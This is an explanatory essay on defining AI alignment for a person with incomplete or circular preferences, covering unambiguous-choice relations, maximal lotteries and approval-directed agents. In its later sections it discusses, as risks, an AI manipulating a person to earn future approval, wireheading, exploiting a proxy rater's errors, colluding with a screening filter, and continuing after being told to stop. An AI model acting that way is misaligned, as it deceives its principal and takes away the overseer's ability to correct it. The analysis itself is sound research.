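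Suppose the job-seeker's weight on pay is 0.7 in some conversations and 0.3 in others, and he always takes the job that scores highest at the current weight. One job then ranks above another exactly when it scores higher at both weights, so he has the same partial order as Mara. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that if a person maximizes some utility function under each condition, and every menu can occur under every condition, then *x* ranks above *y* exactly when *x* has the higher utility under every condition.

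The relation also never overrules a choice, because anything the person chooses from a menu is an optimum on that menu. No other ranking with this property ranks a pair that P\* leaves unranked. If P\* doesn't rank *x* above *y*, the person has chosen *y* at least once when *x* was available, so ranking *x* above *y* would overrule that choice.

### Why the relation has no circles

Suppose the relation contained a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. If the person were offered exactly these three options, she couldn't choose B, because A is available and ranks above it. In the same way, B rules out C and C rules out A. But she has to choose something, so the circle is impossible. The same argument works for a circle of any length, since each option in it has another ranked above it.

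The proof assumes that the person always chooses something and that the menus we count include every finite set of options. Observing only pairs is not enough. Neither is observing a larger menu that adds other options to those in the circle, because she might choose one of the added options.

This causes a problem if she can always decline. Suppose she takes A over B, B over C and C over A, but takes nothing when she sees all three. She never takes B when A is available, C when B is available, or A when C is available, so the relation is circular. Letting people decline is a good way to find gaps, but to rule out circles the AI also needs to know which of the three she would take if she had to choose one.

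### A tenant's choices

A tenant is choosing among three flats, A, B and C, on a website that sorts them by rent. She picks A over B, B over C, and C over A when only those two are available, and she picks A when all three are. Bernheim and Rangel use the same pattern as an example.

She never takes B when A is available, or C when B is available, so A ranks above B and B ranks above C. She has taken C over A from the pair but A over C from the full menu, so neither ranks above the other. When all three flats are available, A is the only optimum. If we had recorded only her choices from pairs, C would rank above A, so the relation would be circular and no flat would be an optimum.

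When only A and C are available, both are optima, even though she takes C from that menu. Bernheim and Rangel defend this kind of result with a shopper who chooses strawberry jam over any other single flavour but takes nothing when offered thirty flavours. She might just be overwhelmed by the large menu, so her choices give some support to strawberry as the best option on it.

The AI could instead copy the tenant's choice whenever it has seen her choose from the same menu. But her choices between pairs form a cycle, so copying them would expose her to a money pump, in which she might lose a deposit at each move.

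The relation is not transitive, because A ranks above B and B above C, but A doesn't rank above C. This weakens Thornley's rule against choosing anything worse than an option the AI has already turned down. Suppose the AI moves the tenant from A to C, which the rule allows because neither ranks above the other, and flat B then becomes available. She would take B over C, but the rule forbids B because it ranks below A. An AI that compares whole plans avoids this if it knows B will become available, because all three flats are then possible outcomes and it keeps her in A. Ranking A above C would make the relation transitive, but it would overrule her choice of C when offered only A and C.

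Now suppose she makes the same choices on a website that sorts flats by size.

| Menu | Sorted by rent | Sorted by size |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | B |
| B, C | B | B |
| A, C | C | C |
| A, B, C | A | B |

She has now taken B when A was available, so A no longer ranks above B. The only ranking left is B above C, so the AI may give her A or B when all the flats are available. If she takes C over B under a third way of sorting, no flat ranks above another and the AI may give her any of them.

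Adding a condition can remove rankings but never add them. An AI can therefore gain more freedom by presenting the flats in new ways until she contradicts herself. To prevent this, someone other than the AI should decide in advance which menus and conditions count.

### Coin tosses and slips

The definition uses every option the person is willing to choose, but an AI usually sees only the one she picked. If Mara tosses a coin to choose between jobs P and Q and the AI records one pick, the relation ranks the job she picked above the other. Even with five independent tosses, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the same job wins every time, in which case the AI records a preference she doesn't have.

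A single slip can make unambiguous choice lose the only clear preference Mara has, whereas repair invents preferences for her. She picked P+ over P 99 times out of 100, and the one mistake is enough to remove the ranking of P+ over P. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the unambiguous choice relation is close to an ordinary utility ranking if every choice nearly maximizes that utility. This covers small errors, but not a rare choice of something much worse.

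We could allow for slips by ranking *x* above *y* if she chooses *y* at most 5% of the time from any menu that contains *x*. In a circle of three options, she would then choose each at most 5% of the time from the menu of all three. Those shares would add up to at most 15%, but they have to add up to 100%, so no such circle can exist. The same reasoning rules out any circle of fewer than 20 options. However, we may then overrule a rare choice that she meant.

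### How much the relation ranks

A cautious relation is of little use if it leaves most pairs unranked. In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2017) measured how much it ranks in practice and compared it with the transitive core, a relation from Nishimura (2018).

The transitive core starts from revealed preference, in which *x* is preferred to *y* if the person has ever chosen *x* when *y* was available. It keeps *x* above *y* only if every other option preferred to *x* is also preferred to *y*, and *x* is preferred to every other option that *y* is preferred to. In the tenant's original case, it doesn't rank A above B because she has chosen C over A but never C over B. It doesn't rank B above C because she has chosen C over A but never B over A. It ranks none of the flats, while unambiguous choice selects A. But the transitive core is free of circles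 whenever we have observed a choice from every pair, so it doesn't need choices from larger menus.

The laboratory data came from an experiment by Manzini and Mariotti in which 102 students chose between plans for receiving €48 in instalments over nine months. Four plans had two instalments and four had three. Each student chose from every possible menu within each set of four, making 22 choices in total. Bouacida and Martin analysed the 54 students whose revealed preferences were circular.

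The field data covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,190 people living alone in the United States. Bouacida and Martin grouped each month's purchases into six categories, such as dairy products and frozen food. They treated each month's basket as chosen over any of the person's other monthly baskets that would have cost no more at that month's prices. All 1,190 people had circular revealed preferences.

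| | Students | Shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs to rank per person | 12 | 7,140 |
| Pairs ranked by unambiguous choice | 80% | 99.1% |
| Pairs ranked by the transitive core | 76% | 98.3% |
| Average optima per menu, unambiguous choice | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| Average optima per menu, transitive core | 1.38 | 1.65 |
| People for whom unambiguous choice is circular | 0% | 21% |
| People for whom the transitive core is circular | 0% | 0% |

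The students' result is fairly good evidence that the relation can be precise. It ranked 80% of the pairs on average for students with circles, compared with about a third for a student who picked at random from every menu. Random picking would still leave some pairs ranked because each pair appears on only four menus. The average rises to about 89% if we include the students without circles, for whom the relation ranks every pair. But for 9% of the students with circles, it ranked half of the pairs or fewer.

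The shoppers' figure is less impressive than it looks. If a shopper spends $300 one month and $150 another at similar prices, she could have afforded the $150 basket in the first month but not the $300 basket in the second. The relation will then rank the $300 basket higher whatever her tastes are. The circles that remain for 21% of shoppers show why the assumption about menus matters, since nobody observes a shopper choosing from every possible set of baskets.

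Neither data set included a deliberate change of context, and each student saw each menu once. An AI that watches someone for years, under many conditions, will record more contradictions. On this evidence, the relation works well for choices that vary a little from menu to menu, but we don't know how much of it would remain after reversals like the job-seeker's.

### Discarding suspect choices

If a person makes the same mistake every time, her choices never contradict each other, and the relation reproduces the mistake. Suppose the tenant always takes the flat with the lowest advertised rent because she doesn't realize that the rent excludes heating. The relation ranks that flat above a similar one that costs less overall. Even an AI that has the heating costs isn't allowed to give her the flat that is cheaper overall, although she would want it if she knew those costs.

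Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding choices in which the person misunderstood her options. She may have overlooked an option, forgotten a relevant fact or wrongly predicted the result of a choice. They call such a choice a mistake if it contradicts her choices in other situations. If American tourists step into a London street after looking the wrong way, we can disregard that choice and consider what they do when they have noticed the traffic.

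Evidence that a choice is suspect has to come from something other than the choices themselves. For the tenant, a short quiz about the heating would be enough. Bernheim and Rangel also use neuroscience to argue that, after repeated drug use, the brain's system for predicting rewards malfunctions when a person sees things she associates with the drug. They conclude that we should rely on choices she makes in other circumstances, such as committing herself in advance.

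Discarding choices leaves fewer contradictions, so the relation can only gain rankings. But which rankings it gains depends on which choices we discard, so whoever decides which choices are suspect can decide whether the tenant lives in A or B. A is the only optimum on the full menu if we discard her choices on the website that sorts by size, and B is the only optimum if we discard those on the website that sorts by rent.

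There is no easy rule for making that decision. Bernheim and Rangel consider several and find problems with each.

- We could ask the person which of her choices should count. But her answer is another choice under a particular condition, and it needs its own reason to take priority. If someone plans on Monday to save money and spends it on Friday, asking her on Monday will probably just repeat Monday's view.
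- We could keep the choices that are consistent with each other. But any single choice is consistent with itself, so we would need to say how large a consistent set has to be.
- We could keep only simple choices between two options. But this removes the larger menus that rule out circles, and the tenant's circle comes back.
- We could follow what she does most often. But the count depends on how we divide up the conditions, and she may think most clearly under a rare one.

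They therefore prefer to discard a choice only when there is evidence that the person misunderstood it. This standard leaves the job-seeker's contradiction in place, because he understands both jobs in both conversations. It also doesn't help when almost all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia. For such cases, they suggest using the choices of similar people, and they accept that this is paternalism.

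Some AI developers treat the contradiction itself as a sign of a mistake. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes a method for training on language models' judgments. The method filters out comparisons that are part of a circle, on the grounds that circles often indicate unreliable judgments. The paper acknowledges that this may discard valid preferences when a judge really has circular ones, for example because different answers are better in different respects. The method also wouldn't help the tenant with the heating bill, since her mistake never produces a circle.

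### A lottery that no option beats

Another approach is to accept the circular preferences and look for a lottery over the options. If a person picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 80%, then whichever option the AI gives her, she would usually pick another over it. But we can find a lottery that no single option beats on average.

To compare a lottery with a rival option, we draw an option from the lottery and ask how often she would pick it over the rival. If we draw the rival itself, we count that as half a win. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the chances of drawing A, B and C. She picks C over A 30 percentage points more than half the time and B over A 10 points less than half the time, so the lottery ties with A if 0.3*c* = 0.1*b*. In the same way, it ties with B if 0.1*a* = 0.2*c*. So *b* is three times *c* and *a* is twice *c*. Since the chances add up to 1, A has a chance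 of 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6.

| Rival | Draw is A (1/3) | Draw is B (1/2) | Draw is C (1/6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The lottery also ties with C, and therefore with every other lottery over the three options. Social choice theorists call it a maximal lottery, and computer scientists call it a von Neumann winner. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that at least one always exists, by the minimax theorem. If one option beats each of the others in more than half of the choices between them, a maximal lottery always picks that option.

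The method handles the gaps in Mara's preferences well. Given her forced answers, any lottery that might give her P would lose to P+, so the method gives P zero probability, while any mixture of P+ and Q is acceptable. An occasional slip in her answers doesn't harm the result, and the AI doesn't have to invent a ranking of P+ and Q.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a language model towards this kind of lottery. They replace the reward model, which scores one answer at a time, with a preference model that estimates how often people prefer one answer to another. The language model then plays a game in which it and an opponent each write an answer, and its reward is the estimated chance that people prefer its answer. In their main algorithm, the opponent is a mixture of the current language model and the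 version from before training.

Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) show in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that this approximates a maximal lottery. The match is inexact partly because training penalizes the language model for moving far from its starting point.

The Bradley–Terry repair gave Mara different scores depending on how often the AI asked about each pair. Munos and colleagues prove that when a reward model can't represent the preferences exactly, it depends on how often each answer appears in training. A preference model learns each comparison separately, so it largely avoids this problem.

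*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that without the penalty, the game's equilibrium mixes several answers exactly when no answer beats every other by majority. It also shows that, under a standard model of how people's rankings vary, circular majorities among at least three annotators become almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same game to diffusion models, which are mostly used to generate images.

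*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a transitive part and a circular part. Its hypothesis is that people rank answers consistently by overall quality but have circular preferences about style. If this is true of one person, an AI could follow her ranking on quality and use a lottery only for her circular preferences.

Most of this research concerns groups. Munos and colleagues interpret the preference model as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer, and they leave open whether individuals have circular preferences. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of a single person. It studies circles in the judgments of a language model that grades answers. Having the model grade answers on each criterion separately reduced the circles but did not eliminate them.

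Their solution is a policy that does as well as possible on its worst criterion against rivals that stay close to a reference model. On instruction following and general chat, it outperformed every method they compared it with. For the car buyer, the AI would consider speed, safety and looks separately. No lottery over the cars could tie on all three, because the fastest car always beats slower ones on speed, so the AI could only keep the worst loss small.

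### Whether a lottery serves one person

In a group, a lottery can be fair. Munos and colleagues give an example of three types of people with different tastes. A nearly even mixture of answers gives each type some weight, while optimizing a reward model would always produce the same answer. This reason for a lottery doesn't apply to one person with circular preferences, because there is no one else to be fair to. If the AI can tell which of her moods will last, it should use that information instead of drawing at random, even though we might call a lottery fair to each mood.

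The guarantee also holds only before the draw. Once the lottery has given her an option, she would swap A for C 80% of the time, B for A 60% of the time, and C for B 70% of the time. Someone who knows the result can make her an offer that she accepts about 68% of the time on average. If the AI gives her B without a lottery, she would accept the most tempting offer only 60% of the time. So for a single choice that she has to live with, such as a flat or a job, she is less likely to want something else if the AI gives her B than if it runs the lottery.

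The lottery can respond to her preferences in strange ways, too. Suppose she comes to like C more relative to A and now picks it over A 90% of the time. The new lottery gives A a chance of 2/7, B 4/7 and C 1/7. C's chance has fallen from 1/6 to 1/7 because she likes it more. This makes sense in a game, where B is the best reply to an opponent who plays C more often, but it is hard to justify to her.

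The maximal lottery also leaves out what a person chooses when she sees all the options at once. The tenant who sorts by rent always takes A from the full menu, but her choices from pairs form a symmetric cycle, so the lottery gives each flat a one-third chance. The unambiguous choice relation selects A, as she would.

A lottery is more useful for small choices that come up often, such as what to cook or how to phrase an answer. It gives her some variety, and always choosing the same option would not please her more often. The lottery also changes gradually as the AI learns more. With a repaired utility function that scores B and C almost equally, a few new answers can make the AI switch from always choosing one to always choosing the other.

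If she agrees to a lottery for a large choice, such as which flat to live in, the AI should draw once and keep the result, since drawing again every month would move her from flat to flat. She can't tell from one result whether the AI used the right odds, so it could show her the odds beforehand and let her roll the die.

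## Defining alignment by what the person would approve of

The definitions so far all start from how the person compares options such as jobs, flats or cars. Another approach starts from what she would think of the AI's own actions. In *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano (2014) imagines an overseer, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

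The definition relies on counterfactual approval, meaning the rating a person would give under stated conditions, so Hugh doesn't have to rate anything. An AI could take thousands of actions a day for Mara without interrupting her, and it could predict her rating of each one as if she had thought for longer than she really has time to.

Relying on the person's judgement also limits the AI. An approval-directed chess program, Arthur, makes the moves that look good to its overseer, Hugh, and these may not be the moves that win. Christiano says the quality of Arthur's decisions can't exceed Arthur's ability or Hugh's, whichever is lower. One way to raise this limit is to have Hugh rate smaller decisions, such as which line of play Arthur should examine next, because a hypothetical Hugh can think carefully about billions of them.

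### What counts as considering an action

Christiano gives a more exact version for an AI that can answer questions in ordinary language. The AI predicts how good Hugh would rate each action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide. It then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. This version specifies the rating scale and roughly how long Hugh has to decide, but a definition that covers Mara has to settle five questions.

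- Who rates? Mara may judge a job differently today than after a year in it. One case in *models of preferences in distant situations* is a person who believes that they would put saving first if they were poor, although they would really put consumption first. The AI gets opposite ratings depending on whether it consults the person now or the person they would be then.
- For how long? A few minutes may capture only a first impression, while very long reflection could change her values.
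- With what information? In a follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano considers an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To rate its choice, a person needs the AI's evidence and at least as much time to think about it, but she doesn't need to find out where the diamond is. This makes rating an action much easier than rating a whole future.
- With what help? In *In defense of maximization*, Christiano suggests that other AI systems could correct her misunderstandings and raise the strongest objections, or argue for rival actions while she moderates.
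- Which description of the action? "Accept P", "leave Q for P" and "take P now and look for P+ next year" could all describe the same email to an employer, and she might rate them differently.

### Ratings without a utility function

Ratings only have to order the actions available now, unlike the numbers in a utility function. Suppose the car buyer, whose preferences are circular, spends an evening looking at all three cars and rates A at 0.5, B at 0.7 and C at 0.6. The AI can then buy B. Ratings on a single scale always give a complete and transitive ordering, and the AI doesn't need her to give the same ratings next week.

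In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano adds that designers can leave other hard questions open, such as how to handle infinite values or very small probabilities. If the AI's current theory of rational choice recommends something repugnant, the person will rate that action low, so the AI won't take it.

Like a utility function, the scale can't represent the gap in Mara's preferences. If she rates P at 0.6 and P+ at 0.7, and rates Q at 0.6 because she can't rank it against P, the AI will choose P+ over Q. Unlike a repaired utility function, though, a rating applies only to the current decision and doesn't commit the AI to anything later.

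Mara can avoid this problem because asking her is also an action she can rate. If she rates it 0.9 for jobs and 0.2 for restaurants, the AI will ask her about the jobs and book the restaurant without asking. Christiano recommends that the person sometimes give consultation the top rating when the stakes are high, even if the AI can already predict what she wants. The AI will then also ask when its prediction is confident but wrong.

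### Approved steps with a bad result

Christiano would also like the AI's internal decisions, such as which calculation to run, to follow predicted approval. He argues that if Hugh is coherent, steps Hugh rates highly will lead to overall behaviour he approves of. The argument also requires coherence when applied to a series of outward actions, and many people aren't coherent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a dollar to act on any of these preferences. He owns C and has $100. If he rates each offer as it arrives, his ratings might look like this.

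| Offer | Rating of keeping | Rating of swapping | Alex then has |
|---|---|---|---|
| C for B, plus $1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | B and $99 |
| B for A, plus $1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | A and $98 |
| A for C, plus $1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | C and $97 |

Alex approves of every step of this money pump and ends up with his old computer and three dollars less, which he would rate below not trading at all. More time to think won't help if his preferences are still circular afterward. Some versions of this trap catch even people who correctly foresee every offer. Mara could likewise approve of moving from P+ to Q and later from Q to P.

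A long series of approved changes can do much more harm. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he approves of every move. After 1,000 moves he has $10 million but is in excruciating pain, and he would rather have stopped near 0.

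We could have the person rate whole plans instead. If Alex rated all four end points at once, he would put C with $97 below C with $100, so the AI would never bring him back to C with less money. Quinn's man could rate all 1,001 stopping points at once, and would presumably choose one with some money and little pain. The AI would then have to stick to the plan, because if it asked again when he reached that setting, he would approve of one more step.

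It isn't always clear that a person's plan should override their later preferences. Stuart Armstrong's *Humans are not agents* describes someone who doesn't want to live beyond a hundred but who will want, every year, to survive until the next. An AI that asks him about one year at a time will try to keep him alive indefinitely, while one that asks about his whole life will stop at a hundred. Armstrong points out that we could resolve the contradiction in favour of either preference. The definition therefore has to specify whether the person rates a description of one year or of his whole life.

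Plans are also harder to rate than single actions. Christiano argues for approval partly because it spares people from evaluating distant futures, and much of that benefit is lost if every rating has to cover the next forty years. Rating a plan for Mara's next two job moves seems manageable.

### Menu, wording and order

In Christiano's version, the AI asks a separate hypothetical question about each action. This is risky when ratings depend on context. For example, the job-seeker gives pay a weight of 0.7 after talk of salaries and 0.3 after talk of hours. If they rate each job at a tenth of its value, their rating of the same job can change with the topic discussed beforehand.

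| Post | After talk of salaries | After talk of hours |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| P+ | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Q | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The AI chooses P+ if every question opens with salaries and Q if every question opens with hours. But suppose the question about P opens with salaries and the other two open with hours. Then P gets 0.48, Q 0.44 and P+ 0.35, so the AI chooses P. He prefers P+ to P in both conversations, yet the AI gives him P because it compared ratings from different conversations.

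Rating all the jobs in one sitting prevents this mistake, but the ratings can still depend on the order of the jobs and on which jobs are included. Suppose Mara gives the first job she sees 0.5. She also gives each later job 0.5 unless she prefers it to one she has already rated, or prefers one of those to it. If she sees Q, then P+, then P, her ratings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so Q and P+ tie. If she sees Q, then P, then P+, her ratings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so P+ rates highest.

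If P had never been on the list, Q and P+ would tie at 0.5 in either order. Adding P, a job she would never take while P+ is available, can therefore lead the AI to choose P+ over Q every time.

When the AI asks also matters. If someone plans on Monday to save but spends on Friday, the AI will help her save or spend depending on which day it asks her.

A designer can reduce these effects by describing all actions in a standard format, showing them together and letting the person revise her scores before she finishes. These measures don't determine whether the format should put salaries or hours first. If the AI writes the descriptions, it can influence the ratings it is supposed to follow.

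### The bridge

Christiano uses the example of a bridge to show what can go wrong when the AI doesn't know what rating the person would give. Arthur, the AI, can drive across the bridge or stay where he is. He estimates a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and he believes that Hugh, who rates his actions, knows for sure whether it will. Hugh always gives the best action a rating of 1 and every other action 0.

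The best action gets a rating of 1, which is crossing if the bridge will hold and staying if it will collapse. Arthur doesn't know which will happen, but the chance of collapse is 1%, so the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying, and he crosses. He would still cross if the chance of collapse were 49%, because this rating makes him pick whichever action is more likely to turn out best. That works for the two boxes, where every mistake loses one diamond, but not for the bridge, where staying by mistake causes a delay and crossing by mistake could kill someone.

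Hugh can avoid this by grading the outcomes. Suppose he rates a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0, and staying *s*, whether or not the bridge would have held. If *p* is the chance of collapse, the expected rating is 1 − *p* for crossing and *s* for staying, so Arthur stays whenever *p* is greater than 1 − *s*. Hugh should set *s* at 0.995 if he wants Arthur to refuse any risk above half a percent.

| Way of rating | Action | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
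|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action gets 1 | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Stay | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Graded outcomes | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Stay | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

But this is the same procedure that gave Bangkok a utility of 3/4 in the holiday example. Staying gets 0.995 because Hugh finds it exactly as good as a 99.5% chance of crossing safely and a 0.5% chance of a collapse. So grading the outcomes brings back a utility function, at least for the outcomes in this decision. Mara can't use the method for job offers that might fall through, because she can't say how far Q lies between P and P+.

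Hugh could instead judge the risk itself. He would set aside what he knows about the bridge, take Arthur's estimate of 1%, and give 1 to the action that seems wiser on that evidence. He wouldn't have to assign a number to every outcome, and his judgements of risk wouldn't have to satisfy Independence. Someone who makes the choices in Allais's puzzle can rate the lotteries the way he would choose between them.

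Hugh still has to weigh how bad the outcomes are, because he must judge whether avoiding a delay is worth a 1% chance of a collapse. He also needs to understand what Arthur knows and which possibilities Arthur is considering. Christiano recommends that Hugh both judge the risk and grade the outcomes.

### Approval now and approval later

Suppose the AI could spend a month persuading Mara that only pay matters and then give her P+. She might rate that plan at 0.9 once it had worked, but at 0.1 if the AI described it to her today. She would rate an open offer of P+ at 0.7 at either time. An AI that tries to maximize her future approval will choose the persuasion, while one that follows her present judgement will make the open offer.

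Abram Demski places this difference within a wider problem in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). An AI that plans to maximize its reward has a reason to wirehead, which means taking control of whatever supplies the reward. Designers can remove that reason by making the AI evaluate each plan with its current utility function. A plan to rewrite the function then usually scores poorly, because the AI evaluates it with the unchanged function. Demski puts assistance games in this category. But they still have to define how much the human likes a plan, which an AI can often influence.

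An approval-directed AI uses the person's judgement of individual actions in place of a utility function. It doesn't plan ahead to maximize approval. Mara, as she is now, rejects the month of persuasion for the same reason that an AI using its current utility function rejects a plan to rewrite that function.

Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a recent training method based on a similar idea. MONA trains an AI to choose each action based on whether a human thinks it is good, rather than on the reward that later steps will bring. This is meant to stop the AI from learning multi-step strategies that exploit a flaw in its reward.

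Present and future approval are harder to separate when ratings arrive late. In one version of Christiano's proposal, the AI learns from ratings that Hugh may enter after the event, so what the AI does in the meantime can affect them. Christiano expects this AI not to try to manipulate Hugh, but he wouldn't use it where the stakes are high. He also lists hindsight as a resource a hypothetical rater could have. Hindsight would tell Mara how a job turned out, but by then the job may have changed what she values. We could combine next year's facts with her present values, but the AI would then have to predict the judgement of someone who will never exist.

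Even when a person judges today, the description she reads can sway her judgement. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano accepts that an AI trained on people's ratings may find actions that distort the raters' judgement as soon as they see them. One possible defence is to also base the AI's internal steps on what people would approve of, since they would disapprove of a search for ways to exploit their mistakes. Critics reply that people can misjudge those steps too.

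### A stand-in for the person

In 2026 the AI researcher Steven Byrnes reconsidered approval-directed agents. He doubts that the training methods Christiano later built around the idea would work very well, but he thinks the idea may be worth saving.

Byrnes compares it to human pride. Suppose someone admires an honest friend and takes pride in being honest himself. He wants the friend's approval, but he doesn't try to get it by faking honesty. Faking it might well impress the friend later, but when he considers doing it, he imagines the friend being appalled. This suggests that a capable mind can work this way, though Byrnes says he doesn't know whether it leads to a safe design. He discusses two difficulties that Demski raised in 2018.

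First, no real person can inspect all the plans. Byrnes estimates that a single human considers millions of plans a year, and an AI would probably have to evaluate billions or trillions, in terms that people may not understand. The AI therefore needs a learned stand-in for the person, which may be wrong.

Choosing the highest prediction makes such errors worse. Suppose Mara would rate each of 1,000 possible actions at 0.6, and the stand-in's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest prediction will be about 0.92 on average, although Mara would still rate that action at 0.6. If the stand-in is least accurate about unusual actions, the AI will tend to choose unusual actions.

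Christiano is more optimistic about mistakes. He expects that if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the AI will act carelessly too, rather than pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values with great determination. He also thinks that even a weak predictor could learn that Hugh dislikes actions that take control away from him. These arguments are reassuring about small errors in the definition of approval, but less so about an AI that searches through many actions, because the search favours whichever ones the stand-in overrates.

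The second difficulty is that the stand-in may lack the knowledge needed to judge the AI's options. If the AI uses the stand-in to plan, the person's knowledge limits what the AI can do. For example, if the AI is trying to invent a new technology and considers an idea she has never heard of, a faithful copy of her judgement is no help in deciding whether the idea is any good.

Christiano's answer is to give the person more help as the AI becomes more capable. *Concrete approval-directed agents* sets out the conditions for this to succeed. The AI must be able to explain its proposals nearly as well as it can choose them, and a person with AI assistants must be able to judge the explanations as well as those assistants could. It must also be impossible for an action to get a good score by corrupting the evaluation. Christiano had earlier proposed screening the AI's output with a slightly less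 intelligent filter, but dropped the idea because the AI and the filter might find a way to communicate.

Some good choices may have no explanation that a person can follow. An AI might predict from data on thousands of careers that Mara would do well at a particular firm, but be unable to give her a reason. If she gives low ratings to proposals she doesn't understand, the AI can never recommend that firm. If she rates them highly because the AI is usually right, her approval is no longer a check on it.

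### A few ordinary hours

The alignment researcher Wei Dai objects that the phrase "considered it at length" needs a definition. The AI has to learn or specify what kind of thinking counts, and it needs an accurate model of the person as she is now to start from. Dai therefore isn't convinced that approval is much more robust than inferring what people want.

Christiano had already given part of an answer in *Approval directed agents*. He worried that very long reflection might change a person's priorities, or even convince the person that they were living in a simulation. So he suggested asking what the person would say after a few hours at their desk under completely normal conditions. A few hours of reflection are close to ordinary life, are easier to predict, and leave less time for the person's values to drift. He expected more powerful overseers could come later, in small steps. The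 case for long, idealized reflection falls under definitions based on endorsement.

Short reflection also has a drawback, because the person may not learn enough to judge well. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano calls it a big open question whether even a week of work with AI assistants would teach people enough to judge an AI's decisions. Mara's choice is much simpler. In a few hours she could read both contracts and talk to someone who works at Q.

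But those hours wouldn't give her a weight on pay, and "normal conditions" covers many different afternoons. Suppose she always rates P+ at 0.7, but rates Q at 0.8 after a crowded day at the office and at 0.5 after a quiet one. If *f* is the share of crowded days, Q's expected rating is 0.5 + 0.3*f*, which is above 0.7 only if *f* is more than two-thirds. Her job would then depend on which afternoons count as normal. If the AI also manages her calendar, it can affect *f*. Christiano's answer greatly narrows the range of conditions, but part of Dai's objection still applies to a person with gaps.

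### Approval and the five tests

Defining alignment by approval always selects at least one action, because some action always has the highest expected rating or ties for it. This holds even for the car buyer, for whom non-dominance rules out every car. The definition can also account for delay. If both job offers will lapse before Mara replies, the AI can consider that when it predicts how she would rate being asked.

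Approval ratings reliably reflect a person's clear preferences only if the person considers the options together. Mara will rate P+ above P if she does this, but the job-seeker got P because his ratings came from different conversations. The AI could protect clear preferences by discarding dominated options before it compares ratings, but it would need to know the person's partial order as well as her ratings.

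Consistency over a series of choices depends on whether the person rates single steps or whole plans. Alex loses three dollars if he rates one swap at a time. He avoids the loss if he rates whole plans and the AI keeps to the one he chose. But the AI must then sometimes refuse a step that he would approve of at the time, and it needs a rule for changing the plan when something unexpected happens.

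An AI that acts on Mara's present approval gains nothing by making her easier to please later, which is an advantage over an AI that maximizes her satisfaction. The incentive can return if she rates actions after the fact or from slanted descriptions. She may also change gradually through steps she approves one at a time, because each step changes the person who judges the next.

Mara can check the AI by rating some of its actions. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, the AI usually acts immediately but occasionally sends a description of its proposed action to a human, who scores it with the help of AI assistants. A second learning system can challenge proposals that look bad. If the AI predicted a score of 0.8 and Mara gives 0.3 after a few hours of thought, she has probably found an error. But for a job like Q, the scores may differ only because she had a quieter day.

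Random checks are slow to find rare failures. Suppose the AI takes 500 actions a day, one in a thousand is seriously wrong, and Mara reviews 1% of them. She will see a serious mistake about once every 200 days, although the AI makes one every two days. Reviewing the most important actions more often would help.

The case is harder when Mara tells the AI to stop but it predicts that she would let it continue after a few hours' thought. Under a literal reading of the definition, the AI should continue. Christiano expects people to rate obeying such an instruction highly, except in extreme cases where the AI has good information. That protects Mara if the AI accurately predicts what she would approve of. If it doesn't, she may be unable to stop it and correct the error, so a designer has good reason to make her actual instruction final.

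## Defining alignment by what the person would endorse on reflection

Approval is a rating of an action, and people usually don't question the values behind their rating, even if they think about it for a few hours. Endorsement is what a person would stand by after learning more and examining those values too. Mara might rate P+ highly this afternoon because it pays well, but after a month of reflection she might decide that she had been chasing her father's idea of success. Under a definition based on endorsement, the AI should act on what she would conclude after that month.

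If reflection also filled the gaps in the person's preferences and removed any contradictions, the AI would have a complete ranking that came from her. The appeal of these definitions depends largely on whether reflection can do that.

### Three things to endorse and three people to ask

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he guesses that it contains a diamond. His helper knows that the diamond is in box B. The helper could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand him B, destroy A with a flamethrower, or secretly move the diamond into A. Fred can end up with the diamond in every case, but he would probably feel differently about a helper who opened the boxes than about one who used a flamethrower.

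A definition therefore has to specify what the person endorses, which could be an outcome (such as having the diamond or working at Q), a value (such as the importance Mara gives to freedom), or the AI's way of acting. Mara might be happy at Q and still reject an AI that hid P+ from her, or she might accept an AI that presented both jobs fairly even if her choice turned out badly.

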